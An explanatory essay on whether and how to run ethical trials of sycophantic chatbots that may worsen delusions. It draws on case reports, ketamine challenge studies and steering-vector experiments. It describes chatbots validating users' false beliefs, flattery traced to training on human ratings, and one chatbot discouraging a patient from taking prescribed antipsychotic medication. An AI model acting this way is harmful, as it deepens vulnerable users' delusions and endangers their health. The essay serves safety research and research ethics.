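# How to Ethically Run Experiments That Could Worsen Users' Grip on Reality

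## Why anyone would run such an experiment

Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots such as ChatGPT every week, for work, company and advice about their lives. Since 2025, journalists and psychiatrists have described users who came out of long conversations with false beliefs they could not let go of, such as that the chatbot was conscious or that they had made a great scientific discovery. In many of these conversations, the chatbot had agreed with them.

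It is still unclear whether the agreement helped produce the beliefs, and this is hard to determine by studying people who have already fallen ill. An experiment could test it more directly by randomly assigning people to a chatbot that agrees readily or one that does not, and comparing the results. But if agreement does help produce such beliefs, some participants may suffer the harm being studied.

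### A case with the chat logs

Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) read the chat logs of Ms. A, a 26-year-old patient at the University of California, San Francisco, and describe her case in *You're Not Crazy*. She worked in medicine and understood how language models function. She took an antidepressant, as well as a stimulant for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, and had never had a psychotic episode. After losing a lot of sleep while on call, she began using GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT. Among more mundane requests, she asked whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself for her to find.

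During another sleepless night, she gave the chatbot details about her brother and urged it to use "magical realism energy". Some replies warned that it could never replace him and that a "full consciousness download" was impossible. Others listed his online traces and described "digital resurrection tools" as an emerging reality. As her conviction grew, one reply read, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something." Several hours later she entered a psychiatric hospital. She was agitated, spoke rapidly, and believed that ChatGPT was testing her and that she could communicate with her dead brother.

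Her belief about her brother was a delusion, a false belief that a person holds with fixed conviction despite strong evidence against it. Psychosis is a broader loss of contact with reality that may also include hallucinations or disordered thought. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) notes that most of the reported chatbot cases involve delusions and little else, so some researchers prefer "AI-associated delusions" to the popular term "AI psychosis". The border between a delusion and an odd idea is blurry. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) points out that delusional beliefs are fairly common in the general population, and that the clinically serious ones involve greater preoccupation, conviction and distress. Because conviction comes in degrees, an experimenter can measure a small shift long before anyone is ill.

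The reassurance Ms. A received is an example of sycophancy, which is agreement or praise that the facts do not warrant. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) traces the tendency to the way developers train chatbots. People rate sample replies, and the developer adjusts the model towards those that score well. Since people tend to like hearing their own views confirmed, the adjustment favours confirmation. Agreeableness, a more neutral quantity, is how far a chatbot affirms what its user says, and it is what an experimenter can raise or lower.

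Each reply also depends on the conversation so far. When Ms. A wrote as though her brother's digital self existed, that premise became part of the input for the model's next reply, and the reply gave her grounds to write with more certainty. A delusional spiral is a long exchange of this kind, in which user and chatbot strengthen each other's false belief. Dohnány and colleagues compare it to *folie à deux*, a psychiatric phenomenon in which two people share and reinforce a delusion. In 300 conversations they simulated with software on both sides, paranoia in one party's message predicted paranoia in the other's next message. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models the loop mathematically at different levels of sycophancy and finds that sycophancy can drive even a user who weighs evidence perfectly into a spiral. These studies show that the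 loop is possible, but neither included human participants.

### What the numbers cover

The most quoted figure on scale comes from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that around 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, a state of abnormally raised mood and energy that can include delusions. ChatGPT had some 800 million weekly users at the time, so this came to about 560,000 people.

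OpenAI presented this as an initial analysis that might change materially, and gave one reason in a footnote. When a condition is rare, even a good test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose one user in 10,000 is in such a state, and a detector catches all of them but also wrongly flags one healthy user in 1,000. Among a million users, it will flag about 1,100, of whom 100 are ill.

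Yet even an exact count would give no evidence about cause without a comparison. Among any 800 million people, many will be psychotic or manic in a given week, and some of them will use a chatbot. The count would include people whose illness began years before they opened an account. To learn whether chatbots add to the total, researchers would need to know the rate among similar people who use no chatbot, or a less agreeable one.

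Reports from those affected leave a different gap. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, analysed 185 accounts that a support group, the Human Line Project, had gathered through its website. About half came from the affected people themselves and the rest from relatives, partners and friends. Clinicians found clear descriptions of delusions in 102 of the accounts, and in 50 of those the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. However, everyone in the sample had come forward to report harm, so it contains nobody who talked to a chatbot for hours a day and stayed well. If chatbots validate the beliefs of those people just as often, we can learn little from the 50 cases about what validation does. Hospital records have gaps too, but they suggest that documented cases are rare. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing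 Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, found 28 among 215,712 patients.

Even with the timing of the reports, nobody can separate the effect of sycophancy from other changes after the fact. Where Morrin and colleagues could date the harm, it clustered in the middle two quarters of 2025. In April of that year, OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic. But in the same month ChatGPT gained the ability to draw on a user's earlier chats, which might matter just as much, and the number of users was also growing.

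### Three explanations

Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist and one of the doctors who reported Ms. A's case, described several ways chatbot use and psychosis could be related in an article by UCSF (2026). The chatbot might bring on psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well, as sleep loss or certain drugs can. It might worsen or hasten an illness that was coming anyway. Or heavy chatbot use might be a symptom rather than a cause, like the many showers one of Sarma's patients takes when becoming manic.

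Ms. A's history can support any of them. The chat logs show the chatbot encouraging her just before her first breakdown, and Pierre and colleagues conclude from them that it facilitated or mediated the formation of her delusions. But she was also short of sleep, taking a stimulant and, by her own account, prone to magical thinking. The delusions returned three months later, after her outpatient psychiatrist had stopped her antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant, and after she had again lost sleep on a journey. By then she was using a newer model, GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Pierre and colleagues count it in favour of a coincidental role that this second episode arose largely without the chatbot's encouragement. Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), in *Characterizing the spiral*, summarise the same episode as a relapse when she re-engaged with the chatbot after the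 medication stopped. Both descriptions are accurate, and with one patient there is no way to choose between them.

A fuller transcript does little to show whether a chatbot caused a psychosis. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who took psilocybin mushrooms, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at a recreational event, then slept about five hours over six nights. He gave Shah and Morrin a long conversation in which ChatGPT affirmed his grandiose ideas and played down the possibility of mania. They still judge the drugs the likelier cause and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative. The chatbot also discouraged him from taking an antipsychotic that the emergency department had prescribed, and he cited its advice when he refused the drug. A chatbot could do that kind of harm without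 having caused the psychosis.

Clinical opinion leans towards amplification. In *Delusions by design?* (2026), Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests that chatbots reinforce delusional beliefs, not that they cause schizophrenia in people who would not otherwise have developed it. Sarma told UCSF Magazine, in *Can AI Cause Psychosis?* (2026), that a chatbot was unlikely to trigger psychosis or mania in someone without an underlying vulnerability, but added that "we don't know for sure". These judgements are reasonable, but they rest on the same kinds of cases, and Augustin and colleagues say that no reported case has established a causal relationship.

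If heavy chatbot use is only a symptom of illness, making chatbots less agreeable won't prevent it, although a change in someone's chats might still serve as an early warning. If chatbots' agreement amplifies delusions, developers could reduce the harm by changing the product.

### What random assignment adds

People who talk to a chatbot through the night differ from people who do not. They may be lonelier, sleep worse, take different drugs or already be slipping into an episode. A researcher can adjust only for the differences she has measured.

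A randomised trial deals with this by taking the choice away from the participants. Investigators randomly assign people to two or more groups, called arms, which receive different treatments. Here, one arm might get a highly agreeable chatbot and another a neutral one. With enough participants, poor sleepers, stimulant users and magical thinkers will be spread roughly evenly between the arms, and so will people with risk factors that nobody has thought of. If one arm ends up more convinced of false beliefs than the other, by more than chance would explain, the chatbot is responsible. The result is an average over the group, so it would not show what happened to Ms. A.

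The three explanations also predict different results. If heavy use is only a symptom, the arms should have similar outcomes. If agreement amplifies existing problems, the arms should differ mainly among participants who already had unusual beliefs or other risk factors. If agreement can produce delusions on its own, the arms should differ even among people with no such history. The comparison isolates the effect of agreeableness only if the arms differ in nothing else, and other chatbot behavior may matter too. *The Dynamics of Delusion* finds that the strongest influence keeping delusional content going was the chatbot's consistency with its own earlier messages.

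A trial that found no difference would be harder to interpret, since the exposure might have been too small. This is one reason to study several doses, where the dose is defined by how agreeable the chatbot is, how long the conversations last and how many there are. If harm rises with the dose, the case for a causal effect is stronger, and developers learn roughly the dose at which harm begins. Hudon and Stip, in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or "AI Psychosis"* (2025), call for prospective studies, which follow people forward in time, to measure dose-response relationships between AI exposure and psychotic symptoms. They also want to know whether a given dose affects people more strongly if they have a trauma history, disturbed sleep or a disposition to unusual beliefs, so that researchers could identify thresholds of safe use.

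However, they mostly describe closely observing people who set their own dose, so the old problem remains that someone becoming ill may raise the dose herself. Dohnány and colleagues come closer to asking for an experiment, offering their simulations as groundwork for controlled tests in longer conversations between chatbots and people.

The number of participants needed is another obstacle. Suppose the true background rate is 0.07% a week and an agreeable chatbot doubles it. By the standard formula, a one-week trial would need roughly 34,000 people in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. University researchers can rarely recruit that many, so they are likely to use a proxy outcome, a milder or earlier measure such as overconfidence. Technology companies have enough users, and they routinely run A/B tests, which follow the same logic as randomised trials. The company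 randomly gives some users one version of a product and others another, then compares what the two groups do.

### Who bears the risk

University and hospital researchers need approval from an ethics committee, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States, before they can start a trial of this kind. The committee weighs the risks to participants against the good the study might do, and can demand changes or refuse approval.

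Weighing the risks against the benefits is awkward here. In a trial of a new medicine, the people who get the medicine run a risk but may also get better. A participant randomly assigned to the agreeable chatbot has no such prospect. The investigators suspect that this chatbot does damage, and if they are right, the effect they hope to find is worse thinking among the people assigned to it. The knowledge mostly benefits future users, who will get a safer product, and the doctors, developers and regulators who need to know what to change.

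The trial may add less risk than it first appears to, because a participant may well be using an agreeable chatbot at home already, with nobody watching. It still adds some risk. At home she decides which chatbot to use and when to stop, whereas in the trial the researchers choose her exposure, and they choose it because it might be enough to harm her.

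## Psychiatric studies that provoked symptoms on purpose

For decades, psychiatrists have run challenge studies, in which they deliberately provoke symptoms for a short time, under supervision, to learn how an illness works. Donald Rosenstein gave several examples in *Psychiatric Symptom Provoking Studies* (1998). Some researchers triggered panic attacks by having people inhale carbon dioxide. Others gave patients who had recovered from depression a drink that lowers tryptophan, an amino acid, to see whether their low mood came back.

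The challenge studies most similar to a chatbot trial used ketamine, an anaesthetic that in small doses can distort perception, disorder thought and cause brief delusions. Ketamine blocks one of the brain's receptors for the chemical glutamate, and researchers suspected that a fault in the glutamate system contributes to schizophrenia, a severe illness marked by psychosis. If blocking the receptor produced similar symptoms, that would support their hypothesis, and a drug that prevented those symptoms might become a treatment. Participants could not expect any medical benefit.

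### A ketamine study, step by step

In *Ketamine-Induced Exacerbation of Psychotic Symptoms and Cognitive Impairment in Neuroleptic-Free Schizophrenics* (1997), Malhotra, Pinals and colleagues gave ketamine to 13 patients and 16 healthy volunteers at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The researchers used structured interviews to confirm that the patients had schizophrenia or a closely related disorder and that the volunteers had no psychiatric illness. Everyone had a physical examination, and nobody had misused drugs or alcohol for at least six months. The patients were taking part in a trial of antipsychotic drugs and had gone without medication for at least two weeks.

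Each participant came for two test days, at least a day apart. They received ketamine through a drip on one day and a salt solution on the other, in random order, and neither they nor the raters knew which was which. Participants had eaten nothing since midnight. Half an hour before the infusion, a rater scored each person's symptoms on the Brief Psychiatric Rating Scale, which has 18 items such as suspiciousness and hallucinations, and tested their memory for a list of words. The participant then received a small dose all at once, called a bolus, followed by a slower infusion over the next hour. For someone weighing 70 kg, the full ketamine dose was about 54 mg.

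Raters repeated the scoring 10, 35, 55, 90 and 120 minutes after the start. On ketamine, the patients' average score rose from 33.5 to 40.1 at 55 minutes and had fallen to 32.9 at 120 minutes, an hour after the infusion ended. The volunteers' average rose from 19.3, near the bottom of the scale, to 27.1 and then returned to 19.3.

The two groups' scores rose by similar amounts, but their experiences differed. Members of both groups felt that time had slowed or that their bodies were changing shape, but no volunteer heard voices. Of the eight patients with a history of hearing voices, four heard them during the infusion, although they had not been actively hallucinating before the study. One patient heard his usual two voices commenting contemptuously on his actions. Another was silent for much of the hour and said afterwards that he had believed the staff were talking about him outside the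 room. Malhotra and colleagues concluded that ketamine could reactivate a patient's own symptoms.

In *Psychiatric safety of ketamine in psychopharmacology research*, Perry, Cramer and colleagues (2007) at Yale University review 16 of their group's studies, nearly all in healthy people, and describe the steps before and after the infusion more fully. The researchers turned away anyone whose parent, sibling or child had a psychotic disorder. In many of the studies, they also gave applicants a questionnaire designed to pick up subtle or near-psychotic experiences, and checked each applicant's history with someone who knew them. The consent process listed hallucinations, confusion and anxiety as possible effects.

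A nurse, a research assistant and a doctor looked after the volunteer during the infusion and had the sedative lorazepam at hand to cut the effects short. The volunteer stayed for several hours after the mental effects had gone, and a doctor examined her before she left. The staff gave her a 24-hour phone number and contacted her later to ask about problems.

Patients needed a slower consent process. *Long-Term Outcome of Patients Who Receive Ketamine during Research* (Lahti, Warfel and colleagues, 2001) describes the one used at the Maryland Psychiatric Research Center. Several people explained the study to the patient on separate occasions, and the patient then had to list its main features and risks. From 1998, an ombudsman also monitored consent and kept in touch with patients throughout the research.

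### The safety record

Ketamine's immediate effect on psychiatric symptoms is large. *Association of Ketamine With Psychiatric Symptoms and Implications for Its Therapeutic Use* (Beck, Hindley and colleagues, 2020) combined 36 placebo-controlled studies with a total of 725 healthy volunteers. It reported each result as a standardised mean difference, the gap between the ketamine and placebo scores divided by a measure of how widely scores vary. By convention, 0.8 counts as large. The difference was 1.55 for positive symptoms, such as hallucinations and delusions, and 1.16 for negative symptoms, such as emotional withdrawal. On one common scale, the total score rose by 18.4 points on average, which in a patient with schizophrenia would be roughly the difference between a mild illness and a marked one.

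Beck and colleagues took the highest dose and the peak score from each study, so these figures are close to the largest effects ketamine had. Only three studies of patients met their criteria, too few to combine into an average effect. Patients' overall symptoms rose in both of the studies that measured them. In healthy volunteers, a bolus followed by an infusion produced a difference of 1.63 in positive symptoms, compared with 0.84 for an infusion alone. Only two studies used an infusion alone, but the comparison suggests that a gentler exposure can still produce a measurable effect.

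The Yale review covers 450 people who received 833 ketamine infusions between 1989 and 2005. Perry and colleagues counted only the psychiatric adverse events that the investigators and ethics committees attributed to ketamine, and found ten, in nine people. None met the criteria for a serious event, which included death, danger to life, a hospital stay and lasting disability. Six people became so distressed that the staff ended the session early. Three stopped responding to speech. One of these three felt as if she were in a film, and saw no need to talk because she thought the staff could read her mind. She spoke again within two minutes of the infusion stopping. Another had nightmares and trouble sleeping and concentrating for several days, and recovered fully within two weeks.

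Even with no serious events among 450 people, the risk could be as high as about one in 150. This estimate uses a common rule of thumb that puts the upper limit, with 95% confidence, at three divided by the number of people observed. In later follow-up, the Yale team reached 100 volunteers after a week but only 34 after six months. None reported psychological problems, but by the same rule the true rate at six months could be as high as one in eleven. The staff usually interviewed volunteers after paying them, a practice worth copying because volunteers then had less reason to keep quiet about problems.

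Lahti and colleagues studied 30 people with schizophrenia who had 90 ketamine infusions between them without a serious adverse event. In interviews a day later, two reported stronger delusions and one reported more visual hallucinations. These changes passed within 48 hours, and the researchers could not establish that ketamine had caused them. They also compared 25 of the patients with 25 similar patients who had joined other research on the same ward. Over about eight months, they found no differences in symptoms, medication or incidents such as fights.

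On average, the ketamine patients ended with slightly milder symptoms, and the margin of error makes a substantial average worsening unlikely. But one or two of the 25 could have been seriously harmed without this showing in the average. The comparison also omitted five ketamine patients who were still on the research ward, and the raters knew who had received the drug, although they did not know that anyone would later make this comparison. Lahti and colleagues acknowledge that their study was too small to rule out negative effects, but they also write that it "strongly" indicates that ketamine does not change the course of the illness, which is a stronger claim than the data support.

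### The dispute of the 1990s

The public argument over such research began with a study that withdrew medication rather than giving a drug to provoke symptoms. At the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), the psychologist Keith Nuechterlein and the psychiatrist Michael Gitlin took people with recent-onset schizophrenia off their antipsychotic medication. They wanted to learn who could safely do without it, because it can cause an irreversible movement disorder. The Los Angeles Times' *For the Sake of Science* (1994) gives the fullest account. Fifty-three patients spent 12 weeks on the drug and 12 on a placebo, in random order. About 40 then went without medication for up to 18 months, and some 70% got worse.

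Nuechterlein had predicted in his grant application that most patients would probably worsen or relapse, but the consent form told them only that their condition might "improve, worsen or remain unchanged". By February 1986, 11 of the first 14 patients in the long drug-free phase had relapsed. Tony Lamadrid, a student, entered the withdrawal part of the research the following year. He killed himself in March 1991, more than two years after his active participation had ended, while the research staff were still treating him and recording his progress. His family asked for a federal inquiry. UCLA denied any connection between the study and his death, and the inquiry did not establish one. The inquiry concluded in 1994 that UCLA had broken the rules on informed consent, but that the study's design and the patients' care had been appropriate.

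Gitlin and Nuechterlein said they had never tried to cause relapses. They said they had observed, under close care, something that happens anyway, since many patients want to stop their medication and many doctors would let them try. Jay Katz, a professor of law and psychiatry at Yale, rejected this. He argued that a doctor would aim first to prevent a relapse, whereas the study depended on observing who relapsed and when, and that patients who mistook the research for treatment had not really consented to it. Patient advocates then turned to studies that used drugs to bring on symptoms. Federal officials were already investigating two in which patients at veterans' hospitals had received drugs such as amphetamines to induce psychosis. In November 1998 the Boston Globe published a series of investigations into both the studies that withdrew medication and those that induced symptoms with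 drugs.

By then the National Bioethics Advisory Commission, which advised the US president, was preparing a report on research with people whose mental disorders might affect their ability to make decisions. *The schizophrenia ketamine challenge study debate* (Carpenter, 1999) sets out the objections the commission had to consider. These were that challenge studies caused distress and perhaps lasting harm, that the patients were vulnerable and got no direct benefit, and that their consent might not be valid.

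Rosenstein, a researcher at the National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), answered these objections before the Commission in May 1998 with an argument he had developed with the bioethicist Frank Miller. He said that doctors in other fields also provoke symptoms, as when a cardiologist makes a patient exercise until chest pain appears. Whether a study is acceptable depends on its circumstances. The science has to be sound, and the provocation should be no stronger than needed to produce a measurable effect. Researchers should normally exclude people with a strong history of suicide attempts or violence from high-risk studies, and should not take a stable patient off medication merely to provoke symptoms. Rosenstein also objected to consent forms that say a study "may not" benefit the participant, because participants should understand that the study is not meant to help them and that it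 deliberately provokes symptoms.

The commissioners pressed Rosenstein on this. Eric Cassell, a physician, pointed out that a cardiac test leads to treatment, and that Rosenstein could promise only that symptoms would probably be mild and short. Protections exist for the cases where they are not. Alexander Capron, a lawyer, asked whether researchers routinely followed their participants over the long term, since a lack of reported harm is evidence of safety only if someone has looked for harm. Rosenstein did not think they did. He knew of one study, which had found no further panic attacks in healthy volunteers a year after they inhaled carbon dioxide. David Cox, a geneticist, was more sympathetic but wanted proof that a study would teach something. He compared an uninformative study to hitting a car with a hammer, which stops the car from running but teaches little about the engine.

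Alta Charo, another lawyer on the Commission, raised a different objection, that researchers in a challenge study do harm deliberately, whereas most research carries only some possibility of harm. Safety data cannot settle this, because someone who thinks it wrong to make a sick person worse for the sake of others will still think so if the worsening lasts 40 minutes. Rosenstein could best reply that a competent adult may accept a known, brief discomfort for a purpose she understands. This is a good reply when the discomfort is in fact known and brief, so the safety data still matter.

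Carpenter supplied some of those data by collecting results from all the schizophrenia patients in North American ketamine studies. He found that their psychosis rose mildly to moderately and for a short time, with no evidence of prolonged harm, and that the few bad reactions responded quickly to treatment. He also judged that the patients had been able to decide for themselves and had been free to choose ordinary care elsewhere. He worked at the same Maryland centre as Lahti's team, so he was defending research close to his own. The Yale group, which included the psychiatrist D. Cyril D'Souza, later made a narrower argument based on their 450 volunteers. They called the risk acceptable for carefully screened healthy people in programmes that monitor them intensively. These replies address the fear of severe immediate reactions well, but they only partly answer Capron because long-term follow-up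 remained limited.

In *An Overview of the Issues*, the opening chapter of its report, the Commission says it requested protocols and consent forms from nearly 60 recent studies that had provoked symptoms, withdrawn medication or used placebos. It received 13 sets. Some of the forms disclosed the risks incompletely, exaggerated the benefits or wrongly described the risks as minimal, which US rules define as no greater than those of daily life or routine examinations. The Commission did not generalise from so small a sample, but the low response rate did not help public trust.

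The National Bioethics Advisory Commission recommended that ethics committees examine symptom-provoking studies with special care, but did not call for a ban. It said committees should reject research on people with mental disorders if the study could be done with other participants. When a study posed more than minimal risk, an independent professional should normally assess each person's ability to consent. People able to consent could agree to a study even if it offered them no medical benefit. For people unable to consent, the Commission proposed a national panel that could approve some of the riskier studies, but never one that "reasonable, competent persons would decline to enter".

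The NIMH, which had funded the UCLA study, was already reconsidering some of this research. David Shore, an official there, told the Commission that studies which might once have kept patients off medication for two months were now planned for two weeks. He said newer drugs with milder side effects made it harder to justify stopping medication at all, and that the institute was organising meetings to reassess the balance. A working group at HHS, the US health department, later concluded that the recommendations should apply to anyone with an impaired ability to decide, whatever the diagnosis. Almost nine years after the report, a Federal Register notice (2007) still described the new rules as something the Commission had called for.

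### What changes when the exposure is a chatbot

Ketamine researchers could defend disturbing people's thinking partly because they could control the dose. A pump gives every participant the same number of milligrams per kilogram. A chatbot trial can give everyone the same model with the same instruction to agree, but how much affirmation participants receive also depends on what they write. Someone who asks whether her dead brother left a digital copy of himself, as Ms. A did, may receive far more affirmation that matters than someone who asks for recipes, and her next message may draw out more. The people most inclined towards unusual beliefs could therefore get the strongest exposure. Researchers can limit the length and number of conversations in advance, but they can only learn from the transcripts how much affirmation each participant received.

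The effect of a chatbot conversation is also harder to end. When the Yale staff stopped an infusion, distress passed within minutes, and they had a sedative in reserve. Closing a chat window ends the exposure but may leave the belief in place. Once ketamine wears off, a volunteer who thought the staff could read her mind can easily attribute that belief to the drug, but a participant convinced that she made a scientific discovery still has a transcript full of arguments for it. Many beliefs formed in a few sessions would probably fade, but a doctor cannot confirm that they have gone by observing her for an afternoon.

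Because ketamine wears off, Malhotra and colleagues could compare each participant's results with and without the drug. If a belief can last from the first period of a trial into the second, that comparison is unreliable, and researchers need separate groups and more people. Ketamine also alters nearly everyone's scores, so 13 patients were enough. A trial that used psychosis itself as the outcome might need tens of thousands of people in each arm, as the earlier calculation showed, and could not give each of them a nurse and a doctor. This is a strong ethical reason to use a milder outcome that appears in more people.

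A trial could bring participants into a clinic for every conversation, as ketamine researchers did. That would be safer, but it would not reproduce much of the exposure in the case reports, where people talked to a chatbot alone for hours when they should have been asleep. If participants use the chatbot at home, the UCLA study is the better precedent. Gitlin recalled patients who seemed fine on a Monday and were severely psychotic by Wednesday night. When one patient relapsed over a weekend, his family tried to reach the research team and got a recording of the clinic's opening hours. A mother said her son hid the voices he was hearing because he wanted to stay off his medication. Someone who enjoys talking to a chatbot might hide her symptoms from researchers for a similar reason.

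Chatbots are also available to everyone, which is the hardest difference to deal with. Researchers could argue that participants may already be using an agreeable chatbot, which resembles Gitlin and Nuechterlein's defence that many patients want to stop their medication. Both arguments work only if the trial resembles what participants would have done anyway. Commercial chatbots also weaken the researchers' control. Participants in the less agreeable arm can use a flattering chatbot outside the trial, which would shrink the difference between the arms. If the researchers withdraw someone because she is becoming deluded, she can continue the same conversation elsewhere. The Yale team asked volunteers whether they had used ketamine since the study, and none said they had. A chatbot team would have to ask about outside chatbot use throughout the trial, and expect most participants to report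 it.

Many of the safeguards from the ketamine studies can also be used in chatbot studies. Researchers can screen applicants and check their history with someone who knows them. They can tell participants plainly that the chatbot may make their thinking worse and that this is what the study measures. They can start with the weakest exposure likely to show an effect, have a clinician see each participant before she leaves a session, and give her a phone number that someone answers at night. Unlike ketamine researchers, they also have a complete record of the exposure, which staff can read while it is still going on.

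A chatbot trial has no counterpart to the sedative, or to waiting until the drug's effects have gone. Longer follow-up has to make up for some of this, but follow-up is the weakest part of the ketamine record. Researchers reached only 34 of 450 volunteers after six months. That was a modest gap for a drug that had left their bodies within a day or so, but in a chatbot trial the same gap could hide the harm that the researchers set out to find.

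## Trials that have already made chatbots more agreeable

Several research teams have randomly assigned people to chatbots that differed in how agreeable, warm or emotionally engaging they were. They measured outcomes such as how sure people were that they had been right in a quarrel, or whether they would take a personal problem to a chatbot instead of a friend. These outcomes are milder than delusions, which none of the teams set out to produce. The trials are still useful precedents for a riskier one because they show how well researchers can control the exposure, what ethics committees have approved, and how much ordinary users change.

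### Two ways to set the dose

A ketamine researcher can control the dose with a pump. The simplest equivalent for a chatbot is a system prompt, written instructions that the model receives before the conversation and the user does not see. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, used system prompts to make two versions of GPT-4o. One had instructions to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite.

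Prompts are easy to use, but they give researchers only imprecise control over how agreeable a chatbot is. It is hard to know how much a given model's behavior will differ between "somewhat agreeable" and "very agreeable". The user's own messages can also override the prompt. If a participant in a neutral arm asks the chatbot to be more supportive, it may comply, and she would then effectively receive the other arm's treatment.

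A steering vector acts inside the model. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and recalculates them in a series of layers before it produces the next word. A steering vector is a list of the same length that researchers add to the activations at one layer. If the activations are *a* and the vector is *v*, the later layers receive *a* + λ*v*, where λ is a number the researchers choose. When λ is zero, the model behaves as usual. Raising λ strengthens the trait that the vector represents, and a negative λ produces its opposite.

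Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, built a vector for what they call relationship-seeking, which includes warmth, humour, simulated emotion and claims of lived experience. They started with about 16,000 pairs of replies, each with one reply that sought a relationship with the user and one that kept its distance. They adjusted the vector until adding it to the model's internal numbers made the warm replies more likely and subtracting it made the distant ones more likely. The method needs access to those numbers, so they used Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, which anyone can download.

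To compare steering with written instructions, Kirk and colleagues wrote prompts that asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for matching levels of relationship-seeking. Another model scored all the replies from 1 to 10. Each unit of λ raised the steered model's score by 2.39 points, while the equivalent change in the prompt raised Claude's by 1.83 and GPT-4o's by 0.78. The steered model's wider range leaves more room for distinct doses. In a separate study, 297 people rated the steered model's behaviour, and their ratings rose roughly linearly with λ.

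The prompted and steered models differed more in stability. In simulated conversations, the user asked the chatbot midway to change its manner, for example to talk like a close friend. The prompted models' scores shifted by about four points, and the steered model's by less than a quarter of a point. Stability matters for safety as well as for the statistics, because an ethics committee approves a particular exposure. Ms. A urged GPT-4o to use "magical realism energy", and a committee would want to know whether a request like that could make the chatbot behave in ways the committee had never considered.

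However, Kirk and colleagues ran this test with λ at plus or minus 1.5. In their trials λ stayed between −1 and 1, where the vector's effect may be weaker. The vector also changed sycophancy along with warmth, raising the model's score on sycophancy tests from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5. People who got a warmer chatbot therefore probably got a more agreeable one too, and the trials cannot separate the two effects. A trial of agreeableness would need its own vector and a check that warmth did not also rise.

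Steering also fixes only the chatbot's side of the conversation, so the amount of affirmation would still depend on what each participant wrote.

### One conversation about a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published their work in *Science* under the same title, reporting three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum's readers had judged the person to be in the wrong. Each participant read a reply that either took the person's side or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people recalled a real quarrel of their own and discussed it with one of the two chatbots for eight rounds.

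After the live conversation, people who had used the agreeing chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right, on a seven-point scale, than people who had used the other chatbot. They were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted their chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. The imagined disputes produced larger effects, up to two points on whether people thought they were in the right.

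One point is a large difference for a single conversation, but the study compared a chatbot that approved with one that disapproved. It had no neutral arm because, Cheng and colleagues explain, people often took "neutral" replies as agreement. Some of the difference may therefore come from people whose chatbot persuaded them that they had been at fault.

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), a later study of 1,099 people, points the same way. It compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one. After a single conversation about a conflict, people who talked to the sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who talked to the neutral one. Blaming someone else is not quite the same as feeling in the right, so both results could hold. But a trial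 that compares agreement only with disagreement may overstate the effect of agreement.

The live experiment by Cheng's team carried some risk because participants could go home and act on what the chatbot had told them. According to the 2025 version of the paper, the researchers asked about relatively low-stakes conflicts to limit distress and sensitive disclosures. To make the experiment realistic, they also checked that the agreeing chatbot endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial chatbots do. This also means that the exposure was close to what participants might have had at home.

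The disapproving arm had its own risk because the chatbot might tell someone who had described a real quarrel that she had behaved unacceptably. In a debriefing afterwards, researchers told all participants which kind of chatbot they had used and explained that the experiment had determined its stance, so its view was not a real judgement of them.

Rathje and colleagues (2025) studied politics in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. As Ibrahim and colleagues summarise it, even a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot led people to hold more extreme political views. Overconfidence is a more useful proxy for delusion than extremity is, because a political opinion can become more extreme without becoming false, while overconfidence and delusion both involve more certainty than the evidence supports.

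### Three or four weeks of use

One short conversation is far less exposure than the case reports describe. In their longest study, Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 American adults for three weeks, randomly assigning them to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one that questioned their views, or no chatbot. Participants with a chatbot were to have 12 conversations of at least seven turns each. All three chatbots ran on GPT-4o. Because language models tend to agree with users anyway, the researchers added a second pass that removed any validation from the neutral chatbot's replies.

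Participants chose from 16 topics about actions of questionable wisdom, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers wanted situations in which uncritical validation could do harm, because a sycophantic reply would differ most from a neutral one in those situations. Cheng and colleagues had instead picked minor conflicts. Potentially harmful topics give a trial a better chance of finding an effect, but they also increase the risk to participants. Neglecting sleep is a good example, because both of Ms. A's episodes followed sleep loss.

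People in the sycophantic arm were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to friends and family. The gap between the two was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral arm, on a seven-point scale. People in the sycophantic arm also rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact slightly lower, at 5.51 compared with 5.70, although they spent no less time with other people. Both differences are about a fifth of a standard deviation, which is small by convention.

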